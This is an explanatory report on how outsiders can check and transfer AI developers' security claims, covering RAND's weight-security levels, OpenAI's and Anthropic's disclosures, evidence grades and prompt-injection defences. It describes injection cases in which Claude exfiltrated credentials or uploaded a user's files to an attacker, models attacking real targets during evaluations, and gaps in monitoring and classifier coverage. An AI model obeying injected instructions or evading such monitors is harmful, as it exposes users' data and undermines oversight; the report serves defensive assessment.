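# Verifying AI developers' security practices and applying them elsewhere

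## Which security practices outsiders need to check

AI security means protecting AI systems, and the computers, data and people behind them, from theft, tampering and misuse. Most of this work is done by developers, the companies and laboratories that train AI models and sell or release them. Developers publish advice on using their products safely and descriptions of how they guard their models. Banks, ministries and other software firms act on both, but they can rarely see the practices described.

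Publishing more information would help only to a limited extent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the important details are legitimately confidential and require an expert to interpret, and that outsiders have good reason to distrust a company's assessment of itself. Outside assessors, who are people or bodies independent of the developer, are therefore needed to check its claims. They check controls, which are specific measures that prevent, detect or limit a security failure.

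### Products, weights and test environments

One group of practices is the defences inside a product, such as those against prompt injection. Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI system reads, such as a web page, that makes the system follow an attacker's instructions. For example, an attacker might email a customer whose AI assistant can read the inbox and send messages, and hide a line in the email telling the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. One defence is a confirmation step, in which the software holds any message to a new address until the customer approves it. The customer and everyone whose correspondence is in the inbox rely on that step. If it fails, they lose data or money, quite possibly without noticing.

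Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. The standard account of why they need guarding is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, published by the US research organisation RAND. It compares reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra with the cost of generating a thousand tokens (fragments of words) from a finished model, which is less than half a cent. These prices are old, but the gap between them matters because a thief pays only to run the model, not to train it. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions.

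A typical control here is a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights. The developer relies on this rule to protect its investment. The public has no contract with the developer but also relies on the rule, because nobody can recall a stolen copy of the model, and the public would bear the harm if someone used it for an attack.

Containment is the practice of keeping a model under training or test from affecting anything outside. The usual tool is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to stop a program or model from reaching other systems. A typical control limits egress, which is data leaving a protected network. Containment protects the owners of every system the model could otherwise reach, who may not know that a test is running. If it fails, the model could enter their systems without their consent. The developer is also at risk. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*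 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) classes models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the building as a form of insider threat.

One control can serve two of these purposes. An egress limit that stops a model from leaving the developer's systems also stops its weights from being taken out. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against rogue models to overlap substantially with defences against foreign states. A confirmation step in an email product, by contrast, neither contains the model nor protects its weights.

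### Transfer, reproduction and verification

People who ask whether a security practice "works" may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether the practice transfers, meaning that it gives comparable protection in a product or organisation other than the one it was written for. The second is whether someone can reproduce the reported result by repeating the test independently. The third is whether someone can verify the claim using evidence the developer does not solely control.

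Take a developer's statement that in its test environment "outbound traffic is blocked by default".

Another organisation can adopt this control in an afternoon, since ordinary firewalls support it. The protection it provides depends on the exceptions the organisation allows. A laboratory running self-contained coding tests can work with a short list of permitted destinations, but a company whose AI agents browse suppliers' websites all day will permit so many that blocking the rest by default adds little protection.

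The statement contains nothing to reproduce, because it doesn't describe an attack, the number of attempts or an outcome. An assessor who set up the same firewall rule elsewhere could confirm that it stops traffic there, but would learn nothing about the developer.

A network's rules for outgoing traffic can't be seen from outside, so verifying them requires access. Someone has to read the configuration and the list of exceptions, and preferably also try to send data out from a machine inside the sandbox. RAND includes similar attempts to extract the weights, both manual and automated, among the measures it expects of developers facing state attackers.

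Confirming one claim about a control can leave others open. A researcher with an ordinary account might reproduce a developer's published attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that succeed) for a browsing assistant. The researcher still wouldn't know whether the defence helps a different assistant with different tools, or whether the developer has switched it on for every customer, as it claims. Similarly, an auditor might verify that a laboratory enforces its two-person rule every day, but the rule may still be useless to a start-up of five where the two approvers are the same two people who want the access.

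Public information is often not enough for outsiders to reproduce, transfer or verify a developer's results. Brundage and colleagues complain that it rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, or shows whether the conclusions generalise or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. The missing conditions mostly hinder reproduction, the doubt about generalising hinders transfer, and the doubt about withheld findings hinders verification.

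Access can be as simple as a physical inspection. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how governments might check on each other, which is harder than a customer checking a supplier. They find that most of the advanced technical methods are years from ready, but that inspecting data centres in person can often replace them. A regulator or large customer could use inspections in the same way. For example, an inspector who can follow the cables may be able to establish whether a network is isolated, which no published document could do.

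### RAND's attackers and security levels

A claim that weights are "secure" means little unless it specifies the attacker. RAND's 2024 report defines five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand the class with the same number. Much of the later discussion of weight security uses these terms, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged.

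| Level | Attacker to withstand | People and time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access |
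| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

The wording is more tentative for SL5, the highest level. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

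To decide what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from password guessing to armed break-in. Experts rated how feasible each was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. As a rule, a countermeasure first appears at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it addresses. The resulting benchmarks list the estimated minimum measures for each level, and each level includes everything below it. At SL2 the developer keeps weights on servers and off staff laptops. SL3 adds approval by several people for sensitive access and a programme against insider threats. At SL4 hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. SL5 requires keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use. SL3 requires two independent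 layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for anyone to achieve at the time.

A limit on output, for example, gives defenders time to notice that a model is being stolen. Frontier models fill terabytes, and a single terabyte takes about 93 days to send through a link capped at one megabit per second (an illustrative figure). RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it an excellent defence that would barely hinder legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and would cripple that work.

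The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. On SL4 and SL5, opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would stop everybody to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper benchmarks are therefore informed judgement, and nobody has tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop.

A more practical problem for assessors is that "we are at SL3" can mean either that the developer has implemented every measure on the SL3 list or that a crime syndicate would probably fail to steal its weights. RAND itself called the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A developer could implement every measure and still have a forgotten, poorly guarded copy of the weights on another server, which the main server's security would not protect.

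The scale covers only the theft of model weights. RAND left out prompt injection unless it leads to code execution, so a customer cannot use a security level to judge whether an email assistant will leak invoices.

### How the scale has changed since 2024

Some developers have built security levels into their own policies. Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the protections a model needs once it reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that this version raises the security level for models open to dangerous misuse to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2. RAND had placed those attackers at SL3. A customer comparing two developers therefore cannot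 assume that the same level number means the same protections.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company depart from its recommended security level. A model's weights must reach that level, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". One permitted ground for that assessment is that the security matches what similar models get. This flexibility can be reasonable, because a company may find an equally good defence that nobody anticipated when writing the recommendations. But an outsider who learns that the weights fell short of the recommended level still cannot say that Google broke its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' policies, found commitments so vague that readers could not easily determine whether the companies had kept them.

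Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND have extended the scale to a second asset, algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and know-how that make models better. They write WSL for the security level of weights and ISL for that of insights, and note that a company might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 at the same time. "SL4" alone therefore no longer identifies what a developer is protecting. Insights are harder to guard than weights. A bandwidth cap can't stop an employee from describing a training method in conversation, and the experts in this study worried most about human sources.

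Work has begun on turning the benchmark's top level, SL5, into a standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from AI laboratories, issued a first draft in March 2026, written as additions to an established US government catalogue of controls. The draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, calls for a network with no outside connections, smaller enclaves inside it for the weights, and a physical limit on the data that can leave each enclave. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft leaves open whether private vetting of staff can ever be good enough. Its acknowledgments include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but it states that being named there does not imply endorsement. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, included the draft in the programme of a July workshop on data-centre security, alongside a talk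 titled "RAND SL3 Standard".

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms will not reach SL5 on their own, because each extra layer of security costs more while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, likewise proposes a national effort. If governments take over part of the work, evidence of security practices will probably become harder for most outsiders to get, because a cleared inspector may be allowed into a government-run facility but a bank's security lead will not.

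*Closing the AI Security Gap*, another commentary, puts the leading companies broadly at SL3 today. It also mentions a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached an Anthropic model through a contractor's access. The breach is relevant to that estimate because SL3 is supposed to cover suppliers too, but one breach does not refute an estimate of what a company can "likely" stop. Outsiders cannot determine from public documents whether the companies meet SL3.

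### The order of work

An assessor can waste a lot of effort by negotiating access to a laboratory before working out what claim the access is meant to test. Suppose a developer announces that it protects its weights "at SL3".

1. State the claim. A security claim is a statement precise enough to be false about what a control protects, against whom, where and when. Here that means asking which models and which copies, on what date, and whether "SL3" refers to the list of measures or to the attackers.
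2. Decide whether the practice fits another system. This step is for readers who want to copy the developer's controls. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust the developer can skip it.
3. Repeat any test the developer reports. If it reports none, as with the blocked traffic, go on to the next step.
4. Obtain the missing information, such as the list of exceptions to a rule or the findings of an earlier security test. Some of it will be too sensitive to publish, and the developer may reasonably show it to a few people only.
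5. Choose an external check strong enough for the decision that hangs on it. A certificate, a security test and an audit give different evidence, and audits themselves vary, which is why Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit justifies.
6. Agree the terms before the work starts: what the assessor may see, how long they have, and whether they may publish a finding that the developer dislikes.

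## Turning a published security statement into checkable claims

Developers often describe their security in sentences that nobody could prove false. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to set out how the company meets several AI laws, includes the sentence "Access is tightly managed." OpenAI doesn't explain what loose management would look like, so an assessor has nothing to check. But an assessor can break most of the surrounding sentences into parts to find something checkable.

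### Seven things to write down

Go through the document one sentence at a time, and split any sentence that describes two controls. For each control, write down:

1. the asset, meaning what the control protects (weights, customer data, the use of a model);
2. the attacker it should stop;
3. the control itself;
4. the systems it covers, including copies, offices and suppliers;
5. the exceptions, and who can grant them;
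6. the period for which the statement holds;
7. the evidence that would show it false, and who has that evidence.

Where the text gives no answer, the reviewer writes "blank" rather than assuming the developer does what a competent company would do. People who know the field well are especially prone to making that assumption. A blank marks a question to ask later and doesn't imply wrongdoing, since the developer may have an answer and a good reason for keeping it private.

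The last item is the hardest. If you can't think of evidence that would show a sentence is false, it isn't a security claim and you can cross it out.

### OpenAI's security chapter

The most concrete passage in OpenAI's chapter concerns model weights. OpenAI states that it protects them with encryption "at rest and in transit" (on disk and while crossing a network), with continuous monitoring, and with access controls such as multi-party approval. For multi-party approval alone, the answers look like this:

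- Asset: model weights, under a heading that limits the passage to "unreleased" ones.
- Attacker: blank.
- Control: approval by more than one person before somebody gets access.
- Systems covered: blank.
- Exceptions: blank.
- Period: blank, apart from the present tense and the date of publication.
- Evidence against: a record of someone opening the weights without anyone else's approval. OpenAI holds those records.

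Even that record might not contradict OpenAI's wording. The list of access controls begins with "e.g.", so it gives multi-party approval as an example and doesn't commit the company to requiring it every time. A checkable version, which one entry in an access log could refute, would read: "Since 1 May 2026 nobody has been able to read the weights of these models without a second person's approval, except in these cases."

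"Unreleased" is ambiguous too. It could mean weights that OpenAI has never published, including those of every closed model it sells, or only the weights of models it has yet to launch. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI applies its risk processes to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally. An assessor should therefore ask whether the security chapter covers a powerful model that only OpenAI's staff use, since a thief would want that model most.

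Encryption is easier to test because an assessor can look for unencrypted copies on the storage systems. The claim still needs to specify the attacker, since disk encryption protects files from someone who steals the disk but not from an intruder whose account can decrypt them. An assessor can also ask who holds the keys.

Some of the wording cannot be disproved. OpenAI writes that it "may" monitor and log the granting of access to model parameters, which would be true even if it never did so.

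OpenAI's statement on containment reads, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Both controls, sandboxing and restricted egress, are testable in principle. But "model execution" could mean test runs, staff experiments or customers' products, and OpenAI doesn't specify which it includes. "Restricted" could mean a short list of permitted destinations or a generous cap on volume. "By default" implies that there are exceptions, but OpenAI doesn't list them.

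These gaps make the statement very hard to refute. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's disclosures, mentions failures at OpenAI that led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Even an event like that would not settle whether the sentence about egress was false, because OpenAI could answer that the runs involved fell under an exception. To check that answer, an assessor would need the list of exceptions in force at the time.

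OpenAI also states that "independent assessments validate effectiveness". It later lists red teaming (staged attacks), penetration testing, vulnerability scanning, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification as "internal and external assessments". Only outside firms can carry out the SOC 2 audits and ISO 27001 certification, and they examine a defined set of systems. OpenAI doesn't say whether its own staff did the other assessments. It names no assessor, date, scope or result.

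"Validate" also implies that every assessment came out well, which would be unusual, since a good assessment nearly always finds problems. The useful questions are who assessed which controls and when, how many problems they found, and how many remain open. The easiest part to check is whether OpenAI has the certificate and whether the scope written on it includes the machines that store weights.

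In fairness to OpenAI, it calls its list of measures "non-exhaustive". A measure missing from the chapter may well exist.

### Anthropic's account of weight security

Anthropic has published more detail, in three reports. The earliest, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), accompanied the release of its model Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own tier of protections and differs from RAND's SL3.

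The 2025 report specifies the attackers Anthropic aimed to stop: criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, "basic" insiders and states carrying out untargeted attacks. Anthropic excluded states that target it specifically and "sophisticated" insiders. The report defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

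Anthropic's two-party rule required any employee who needed the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation. The permission later expired automatically. The security claim doesn't cover a dishonest researcher who can request access, although the rule sounds like protection against one. Anthropic described the benefit mainly as making a single compromised account less dangerous. It didn't say how many employees could request access. If the number is large, the claim covers far fewer insiders than most readers would assume.

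In other parts of the statement, Anthropic acknowledged that its work was unfinished. It called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough "over time" to make theft very difficult. It gave no rate, so readers could not calculate how many days a theft would take. It also planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls", which means that some existed. Outside auditors had examined the initial design of the controls and suggested important improvements, but a design audit provides little evidence of whether people follow the controls.

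Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls on model weights. Some are specific enough to test in an afternoon. For example, staff devices run only pre-approved software, and users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Others are vaguer than before. The entry on two-party approval has shrunk to one sentence, and Anthropic says in a footnote that it removed some content for public safety. The claims cover only ASL-3 models, so they leave out Claude Haiku 4.5, a widely used commercial model.

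Anthropic also explained in February that it had stopped defining ASL-3 by a list of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid". It kept only the aim of being highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights. A company can have sound reasons for such a change, since a fixed list goes out of date, but the change leaves outsiders without a list of controls to check.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the ten controls are the same, and the excluded attackers are still sophisticated insiders and states with novel attack methods. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can currently stop these attackers. The main change for an assessor is that Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. In February, only the two-party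 rule had a visible redaction. The controls may have acquired more exceptions since then, or Anthropic may be signalling them more openly. Either way, an assessor now has to treat each of the ten controls as possibly qualified.

| | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Blank | Non-state groups, basic insiders, untargeted state attacks | Most non-state groups, unsophisticated insiders | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies |
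| Models | "Unreleased", undefined | ASL-3 models, starting with Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 models | ASL-3 models |
| Second person's approval | Given as an example | Required, with a time limit | Required; some text removed | Required; may carry a hidden caveat |
| Limit on outgoing data | "Restricted", for model execution | Preliminary cap, no figure | Cap, no figure | Cap; may carry a hidden caveat |
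| Exceptions | Implied, not listed | Admitted, not listed | Not listed | Caveats on six controls, removed |
| Outside assessment | Claimed; no assessor or result | Audits of the design; few details | None named for weight security | No outside review of the report requested |
| Period | Blank | Blank | Blank | Up to 15 July 2026 |

Anthropic's columns have fewer blanks, which makes its claims easier to check but doesn't make its weights safer. Google is not in the table because the security levels in its Frontier Safety Framework are targets for a model's protection, which can't be compared with descriptions of controls already in place.

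### True controls with incomplete coverage

The most common error in reading these documents is to assume that a true statement about a control applies everywhere the control should run. Anthropic disclosed a clear case in August 2026.

The control was a set of blocking classifiers, separate models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and stop answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic described them as "consistent across environments". In a companion report on deployment safeguards, Anthropic added that it let some manually vetted users work without the classifiers' restrictions.

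From that month until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable weapon-makers Anthropic worries about. A software flag meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught.

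The classifiers were real, and they may have worked as described for ordinary customers. The phrase "consistent across environments" is also defensible, because Anthropic wrote it about partner companies' platforms that host its models, and a contractor platform may not count as one. The statement about vetting is harder to defend, because it was accurate only if "users" meant customers.

Anthropic itself had missed the gap. In August it admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has now raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff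 read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the exercise transcripts picked at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That is fairly reassuring, although Anthropic chose the method, ran the model and interpreted the results. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but concedes that finding it makes it more likely that similar problems exist.

An outsider should have asked what routes anyone can use to send a prompt to a model that needs these classifiers, and what share of the exchanges on each route the classifiers check.

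The second half, the comparison of two counts, matters more because it would not have depended on anyone's memory. A list of routes drawn up from memory could have left out the contractor platforms, since Anthropic wasn't thinking of them as a risk. The servers that run the models can count every exchange, and the classifiers can count every exchange they check. The difference would have been many millions. Asking how often the classifiers had flagged a contractor would have been misleading, because with the logs missing, the answer would have been a reassuring zero.

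A second failure on the contractor platforms shows why it helps to state which asset a claim covers. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They had access to that model for about two weeks. The incident counts against any claim that only authorised people can use the models, but it does not contradict the claims about weight theft, because nobody took any weights.

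The word "cover" needs the same care. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended offline monitoring, which means checking records of model activity afterwards, to "most other forms" of internal use of agents, but it doesn't describe the rest. A monitor may also read only a sample of the activity it covers. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports that Anthropic checked every extended-thinking completion from common agent software, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic involving tools and 0.02 per cent of traffic that fit no other category. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the 0.2 per cent category.

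The scope of a published number can also be unclear. After Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real targets in three incidents during evaluations, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress sent a follow-up letter asking what period, models and types of evaluation the company's review of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other incidents. The letter treats 141,006 as the number of runs reviewed, but thezvi took it to be the number of times a model had unintended access to the internet. A sentence on scope would have prevented this confusion.

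### Grading the evidence

Once the claims are separate, each can have a grade for the evidence behind it. Four grades are enough:

- Stated: the developer asserts the claim and offers nothing else.
- Documented: the developer has shown a record from the work itself, such as a firewall configuration, an access log or a list of exceptions.
- Tested: someone has tried to defeat the control and has reported the method, the number of attempts and the result.
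- Independently confirmed: an outside assessor has found the claim true from evidence the developer doesn't solely control, and has specified the systems and dates.

Almost everything in the table above is at the "stated" level, including OpenAI's sentence about independent assessments, because saying that somebody has confirmed a claim is still only an assertion. Anthropic's disclosure of the contractor gap is also only "stated", although most readers will rightly believe it more readily than self-praise, since a company has little reason to invent a failure.

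A grade should apply only to the exact claim that the evidence supports. Anthropic's February report described an AI supervisor that checks Claude Code, the company's coding tool, for harmful actions. The supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 synthetic attacks, all 37 attacks from the UK's AI Security Institute, and 98 per cent of 46 attacks from other outside researchers. These results justify a grade of "tested" for the claim that the supervisor recognises such attacks when it is shown them.

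The claim that Anthropic would notice an attack does not qualify as "tested". For over 90 per cent of employees, the supervisor checked at least a tenth of the tool's code edits and commands, so many may have gone unchecked. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model filtered out common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not evaluated the filter. The supervisor, the filter or the researcher could miss a real attack.

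An outsider's involvement is not enough for the top grade either. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research with access to some non-public material. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk, so describing the section only as "reviewed by METR" would be accurate but misleading. The review also did not cover weight security. Because METR expected Anthropic to revise the text, it published two versions of the review, one for the report as first received and one for the anticipated changes. Anyone who cites an outside review should check which version of which section it covered.

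Giving a reviewer access to internal records adds little if the reviewer isn't independent of the developer. For the August report, Anthropic gave one of its own models, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for omissions. According to The Next Web, the model found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic, to its credit, published the criticism. But Anthropic built the reviewer, set its task and controlled what it could read, so the review can't qualify any claim as "independently confirmed". Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its management, to request an external review of these reports, but the Trust had not requested one when the August report came out.

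Converting the grades to numbers, from 0 for "stated" to 3 for "independently confirmed", and adding them up is a mistake. The grades have an order but no fixed distance between them, so a sum has no clear meaning. They also rate the evidence for a control, not its quality, so a weak password rule gets the top grade if an auditor independently confirms that it exists. And a total rewards developers for concentrating on easy claims. A developer could have auditors confirm ten easy claims, leave the one hard claim at "stated", and still score 30 out of 33.

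Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, scored controls in five open-source AI projects from 0 to 3 based on files that can be inspected, and used the scores to calculate how feasible various attacks would be. They then raised a chosen group of controls to the maximum score and recalculated. The overall risk index fell from 198 to 184 for one project and from 324 to 266 for another. The risk from the worst attack did not change because it depended on controls outside the chosen group, so an attacker would use that attack instead.

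Listing each claim with its grade lets readers look at the grades their decision depends on. If they are worried about theft of weights, the grade that matters may be the one for second-person approval on every copy, including copies at a cloud provider. Confirming a claim about staff laptops doesn't raise that grade.

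## Judging whether agent security guidance applies to another product

A security claim backed by excellent evidence may not help someone building a different product. This matters especially for AI agents, systems in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser, an inbox or a payment service. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all publish advice on protecting agents from prompt injection, and other firms apply it to agents with different models, tools and users.

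Security advice for one product can be unsuitable for another, even within the same company. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Code at first asked users to approve every file change, shell command and network connection. Most of those users are developers who can read the commands. When Anthropic built Claude Cowork, a similar agent for office work, it concluded that this approach "may not transfer", because people who don't program can't judge whether a line of shell code is safe. It instead ran the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with little access to the real one beyond the folder the user has chosen.

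### Four kinds of recommendation

The published advice mixes general principles, design rules, product settings and measured results. Each kind is harder to apply to another product than the one before it, because it depends on more details that the other product may not share.

The principle "Assume context is untrusted", from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), applies to any agent that reads outside material, whatever the model, but it leaves nearly every decision to the builder.

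Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. An assistant that reads a customer's email and sends replies has all three. Its builder could restrict it to mail from trusted senders, remove its access to the private inbox, or let it write only to trusted recipients. The rule works with any model, but only for products that can do without one of the properties or provide supervision. Meta published no tests of the rule and warns that designs that follow it can still fail.

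Guidance about product settings is harder to apply to another product because more has to match. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "Watch mode" in which the user must confirm sensitive actions such as payments. For guidance that relies on this mode to apply to another browser, that browser would need an equivalent feature, a reliable way to recognise a payment and an attentive user.

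Measured results transfer least well to other products. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on single attempts and 5 to 6 per cent after 100 adaptive attempts. Those figures don't apply to other models. Even a firm that connects Opus 4.7 to its own tools has only some reason to expect a low success rate, and doesn't know what that rate is.

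One document often contains several kinds of guidance. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) offers the principle of asking what controls a human employee would have in the same position. It also offers a design rule, which is to look for routes from a source (content an attacker can influence) to a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). It then describes Safe Url, a feature that detects when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either asks the user or blocks the transfer. A firm using another model can apply the principle and the design rule, but it would have to build its own version of Safe Url.

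The order has exceptions. Anthropic has published the code of Claude Code's sandbox, so another team can run the same sandbox. The code may transfer better than a design rule that each team interprets for itself.

### The dependency test

The following steps work for any recommendation, although a general principle needs turning into a specific control first.

1. Name the mechanism that gives the protection. "Watch mode" is the name of a feature. The mechanism is a person who sees a payment coming and refuses it.
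2. List what the mechanism depends on. Common dependencies are a specially trained model, a classifier that recognises attacks, a permission system and a human who is present.
3. Check each dependency in the new system, by looking at how it actually runs. A permission system with the same name may have different defaults.
4. Retest the control there, with attacks designed for the new system and with ordinary work. A control that blocks attacks by blocking everything has failed too.
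5. Record what nobody tested, so that the next reader doesn't mistake a gap for a pass.

Step 2 is the easiest to get wrong, as Anthropic found with the list of internet addresses that Claude Cowork may contact. The list stops data from going to any other address, but it protects users' data only if the permitted addresses can't be used to send data to an attacker. The list had to include Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it, and anyone with an account can upload files there. An outside researcher demonstrated the problem with a malicious document containing hidden instructions and the attacker's account key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

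Anthropic fixed this with a filter inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token. A company that copies the list of permitted addresses without the filter will have the same vulnerability wherever a permitted site accepts uploads, as many document-sharing sites do. It should check what a stranger with an account could do at each permitted address.

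A new security control can also stop an existing one from working. Corporate security teams often rely on software that monitors the programs on each laptop, but that software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that these logs are not equivalent to live monitoring. A bank that needs live monitoring would have to weigh that loss against the benefit of isolation.

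### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

A developer can train a model on examples of attacks until it usually ignores planted instructions and carries on with the user's task. Google trains Gemini this way, according to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). OpenAI says most attacks it sees on ChatGPT fail because of its safety training, but it gives no rate.

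The main advantage is that the agent can still change its plan when it reads something unexpected on a page, and the builder doesn't have to redesign the product.

However, the protection depends on the model's weights, so it doesn't carry over to another model. A firm that switches models loses it even if it copies every prompt and setting. A new version of the same model may also behave differently. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by trial and error, that searches for new exploits. The Decoder reported that after this attacker found a new class of attack, OpenAI gave the Atlas agent a newly trained model. Results for the old model are weak evidence about the new one, even though the product's name is the same.

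Training also depends on whether the model can tell the user's instructions from everyone else's. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested this by emailing a colleague a prompt and asking them to run it in Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, there was nothing suspicious for the model's defences to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have helped.

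Some other products may have a serious security problem even if their model resists instructions injected into web pages very well. For example, a help desk might pass each customer's email to its agent as if it were the user's request. The model may then obey the customer, because the help desk has put an outsider's text in the user's place.

Some firms add a classifier that reads incoming text and blocks anything resembling an attack. Because it is separate software, they can install it with any model, but results with one model may not hold with another. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models with attacks that an AI system rewrote after each failure. On GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the classifier PIGuard stopped every attack from a fixed list, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28 per cent of the time. OpenAI is sceptical of such filters because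 the best attacks now read like ordinary business messages, so spotting one is about as hard as spotting a lie. One 2025 attack on ChatGPT, disguised as a follow-up about a staff restructuring, worked half the time in testing.

Five defences in the *AutoDojo* study kept the success rate of the fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini. Of these, only Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call, also withstood the rewritten attacks. Ma and colleagues found that "system-level" defences often did better, but this is weak evidence that restricting agents works better than training them, because the category includes models trained to ignore instructions in the data they read. They also found that most of the ten defences were either insecure or made agents much less useful.

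Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user didn't name an action and left the choice to the content, as in "do whatever this email asks". A firm whose staff write such requests should therefore expect more attacks to succeed than in a benchmark full of precise requests. For much the same reason, OpenAI advises Atlas users to give specific instructions.

### Restricting what untrusted text can influence

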